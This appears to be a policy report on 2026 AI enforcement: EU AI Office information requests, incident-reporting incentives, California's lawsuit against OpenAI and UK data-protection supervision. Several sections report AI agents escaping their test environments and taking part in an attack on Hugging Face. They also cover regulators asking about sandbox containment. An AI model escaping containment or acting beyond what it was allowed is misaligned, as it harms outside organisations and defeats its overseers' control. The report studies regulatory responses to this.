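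Suppose the company with €30 billion in turnover has an incident that harms nobody outside the company, and reporting it would cost €20 million in delays and lost customers. The company puts the chance that the AI Office finds out at 2%, and the chance of the maximum €900 million fine if it does at 50%. The expected penalty for not reporting is €9 million, which is less than the cost of reporting. Raising the EU ceiling from 3% to 4% of turnover would increase the expected penalty to only €12 million. If employees had a safe way to report the incident and the chance of discovery rose to 10%, the expected penalty would be €45 million, and the company would file the report.

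### Ways of finding out

Employees are the most obvious source of information about violations, and regulators are encouraging them to report. The EU's AI Office has set up a confidential whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on another company's model. Those businesses also have a legal right to complain that a provider has broken the AI Act, and a well-supported complaint can lead to an inquiry, according to Mondaq. California's attorney general has publicly asked anyone with information about OpenAI to come forward.

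Outside evaluators can find what a developer has missed or left out, if they have access. In May 2026 the Commission still depended on developers' goodwill for that access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered it access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. Anthropic had made no such offer for its Mythos model after four or five meetings, and only Britain's AI Security Institute had been able to test that model directly.

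Since August the Commission has been able to order access to a model and appoint independent experts to test it. Before appointing an expert, it must consider whether that person has had a contract with the provider in the previous twelve months, and the provider can object to the choice. The Commission does not seem to have ordered an evaluation yet. Evaluators can observe what a model does during their tests, but to find out what it did last July they need logs, which the developer keeps.

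The AI Office also needs staff for this work. It had more than 140 earlier this year, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Fortune (2026) reported that at the end of July the Commission was adding 38 more and reserved the right to interview company employees during investigations. According to Mondaq, the power to interview people and inspect premises applies to AI systems, such as a chatbot a company builds on its own model, but not to the models themselves.

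Fines for refusing to provide information solve part of the problem, because the AI Office can tell when a company has not answered its letter, even if it can't see a hidden incident. Refusal carries the same maximum fine as breaking the underlying rule. In the example, a company that ignored a direct question about incidents would raise its chance of detection from 2% to 100%. Even if the Commission then imposed the maximum fine in only one case out of five, the expected penalty would be €180 million.

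A company can still give a false or partial answer, which may be as hard to detect as the incident itself. But it would have to put that answer in a formal document and get more people to go along with it. Under Article 91, the company remains fully responsible even if its lawyers wrote the answer. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed based on misleading information. Several authorities are asking about the same events, so a developer that leaves something out of one reply has to leave it out of all of them to keep it hidden. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Fifteen states separately demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

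Penalties for refusing to answer a regulator do not guarantee candid answers. In EU competition cases, a company must hand over facts and documents but need not admit an infringement, and the same limit would probably apply to AI developers.

### The AI Office's first requests

The Commission sent its first information requests on Monday, 24 August 2026, the date Mätzler gives. Other accounts date them as late as 1 September, but two news services had already reported them on 26 August. In one of those reports, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Mondaq's date of 29 August falls on the weekend when Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn, and the Commission confirmed them to reporters on 1 September, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of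 companies using new AI powers* (2026).

The Commission asked two sets of questions. In one, some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the Commission asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The other set, on copyright and training data, went to companies that had not published a training-data summary or had not responded to informal approaches about copyright.

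Euractiv and Mondaq report more than 30 companies in the copyright group, while AFP gives that figure for all the requests. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers had not received a request because the Commission had been talking closely with them for months. The Commission calls these conversations its "first tool of choice", so it seems to be moving up the enforcement pyramid step by step.

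The letters were headed "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company's lawyers because companies do not have to answer a simple request under the part of the Act on AI systems, according to Mondaq. But under Article 91, which governs general-purpose models, the provider "shall supply" the information. If a company doesn't respond, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine, Euractiv reports.

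By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report. Most recipients must therefore have answered within seven weeks. Some had previously ignored informal questions, so the threat of a fine probably helped prompt the replies. But answering a letter takes little effort and the replies are not public, so the number of replies is weak evidence of their candour. The recipients also included Chinese companies. If these replied too, they did so even though the Commission might find it about as hard to collect fines from some of them as European regulators have found it to collect from Clearview.

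### Agents that left their test environments

The AI Office later sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the summer's incidents because it judged the documents they had voluntarily provided insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported most of this on 14 October. According to Bloomberg, the Commission asked for more details of the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

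Bloomberg also reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings can lead to a fine, but the Commission has not yet accused either company of breaking the Act.

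Whether the Act applies at all is in dispute. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they become enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave the example of the attack on Hugging Face, which operates around the world. The Commission compares such cases to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

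The wording of the exemption doesn't settle the matter. It excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing that a company arranges outside the laboratory to gather data, and nobody arranged for an agent to escape onto the internet. Bloomberg's sources mention another argument the Commission has. A provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce its risks, and the incidents could count as a failure to do so during internal research. Arab 48 reports that Virkkunen also says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. This argument is stronger if the model in the test was already on sale than if the company had never released it.

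A company that agreed with Scannell would object to the Commission's authority, not to the content of the rule. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly raised that objection. Both signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to reporting serious incidents, and both replied to the requests. A fine would give them a much stronger reason to raise it in court. They might also expect support from Washington, since President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

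Virkkunen's list of incidents included Google DeepMind and Meta, but the reported proceedings concern two companies that had publicly described their own failures. Although the attack on Hugging Face may simply have been the most serious incident, other developers could conclude that disclosure attracts investigators. Competition authorities faced the same problem with cartels and solved much of it by letting the first member to confess escape the fine. The AI Act has no such programme, although the Commission could consider a company's openness when it sets the amount. Full immunity would go too far, because a company could then avoid a fine for any failure by disclosing it.

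### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California moved faster than the Commission. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September, subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, and sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November. According to The Vanguard USA, his office says that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted more than two days. It also says that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. No court has tested these allegations.

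The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's inquiries by providing little more than public material, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen partly blacked-out messages to outsiders. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the attorney general's office thinks the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

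OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would keep doing so. He listed a technical report, a separate independent report, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that act against instructions, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has found. He was objecting to unequal treatment, and OpenAI has not said that California lacks the right to regulate it.

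Outsiders cannot judge who is right about the subpoenas because they have seen neither the questions nor the answers. A lawsuit partly changes this, since both sides have to exchange evidence and a judge can decide whether a reply is adequate, order the company to produce documents, and punish it for contempt if it refuses.

The legal grounds are California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, which is conduct that endangers the community. Neither the attorney general's statement nor the press coverage mentions SB 53 as a ground, although the state wrote that law for companies like OpenAI. Bonta has not publicly explained the choice, but the terms of the two laws suggest possible reasons.

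- SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes injury or death, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have hurt nobody.
- SB 53's penalty clause provides only for capped fines, whereas Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.
- The Unfair Competition Law reaches deceptive statements in general. SB 53 punishes particular kinds of false statement, mainly about catastrophic risk.

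SB 53 might still be relevant to the case, because the Unfair Competition Law allows claims based on breaches of other laws. But the expected penalty for a safety failure in California now depends mostly on older, general laws. These have no penalty cap comparable to SB 53's and apply regardless of how many operations were used to train the model. They are also vaguer, and a company that learns what it should have done only from the lawsuit has a better case for calling the penalty unfair.

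### What the demands have changed

| Demand | Reported response |
|---|---|
| EU requests on safety and copyright, August 2026 | More than 30 companies replied |
| EU requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents | Both replied, after the AI Office found their voluntary documents insufficient |
| California subpoena to OpenAI, September 2026 | Mostly public material, according to the attorney general; constructive engagement, according to OpenAI |
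| UK data protection supervision, over two years | Ten developers made or promised changes |

In the British example, developers changed their conduct the most and faced the least coercion. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator that is still trying to fine Clearview, spent two years examining how AI developers use personal data. It then named ten that had changed their practices or agreed to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* reports that X and xAI were not on the list and that the regulator is investigating them.

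The improvements concern how clearly companies explain their use of personal data, how they justify it and how they handle people's requests, according to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*. Some are promises that nobody can check yet. The regulator had the power to fine all ten companies and, as far as is known, fined none of them over these practices. The possibility of fines may have helped. But none of the ten is known to have rejected the rules, so this was easier than compelling a company that does.

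OpenAI has changed its safeguards since July, but it presents the changes as a response to the attack. They would be better evidence that legal demands work if they had come after the subpoena and matched its requirements. The effect of the EU requests is also unclear, because the companies handed over information but no public report links a request to a change in how any of them tests or secures its models.

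Publication of the training-data summaries will be easier to track, because the Commission knows which companies it wrote to on 24 August and anyone can check their websites. If a company that ignored a year of informal reminders now publishes a summary, the most likely cause is the formal request and the threat of a fine. Google and OpenAI are the obvious companies to watch, though neither has confirmed receiving the copyright questions.
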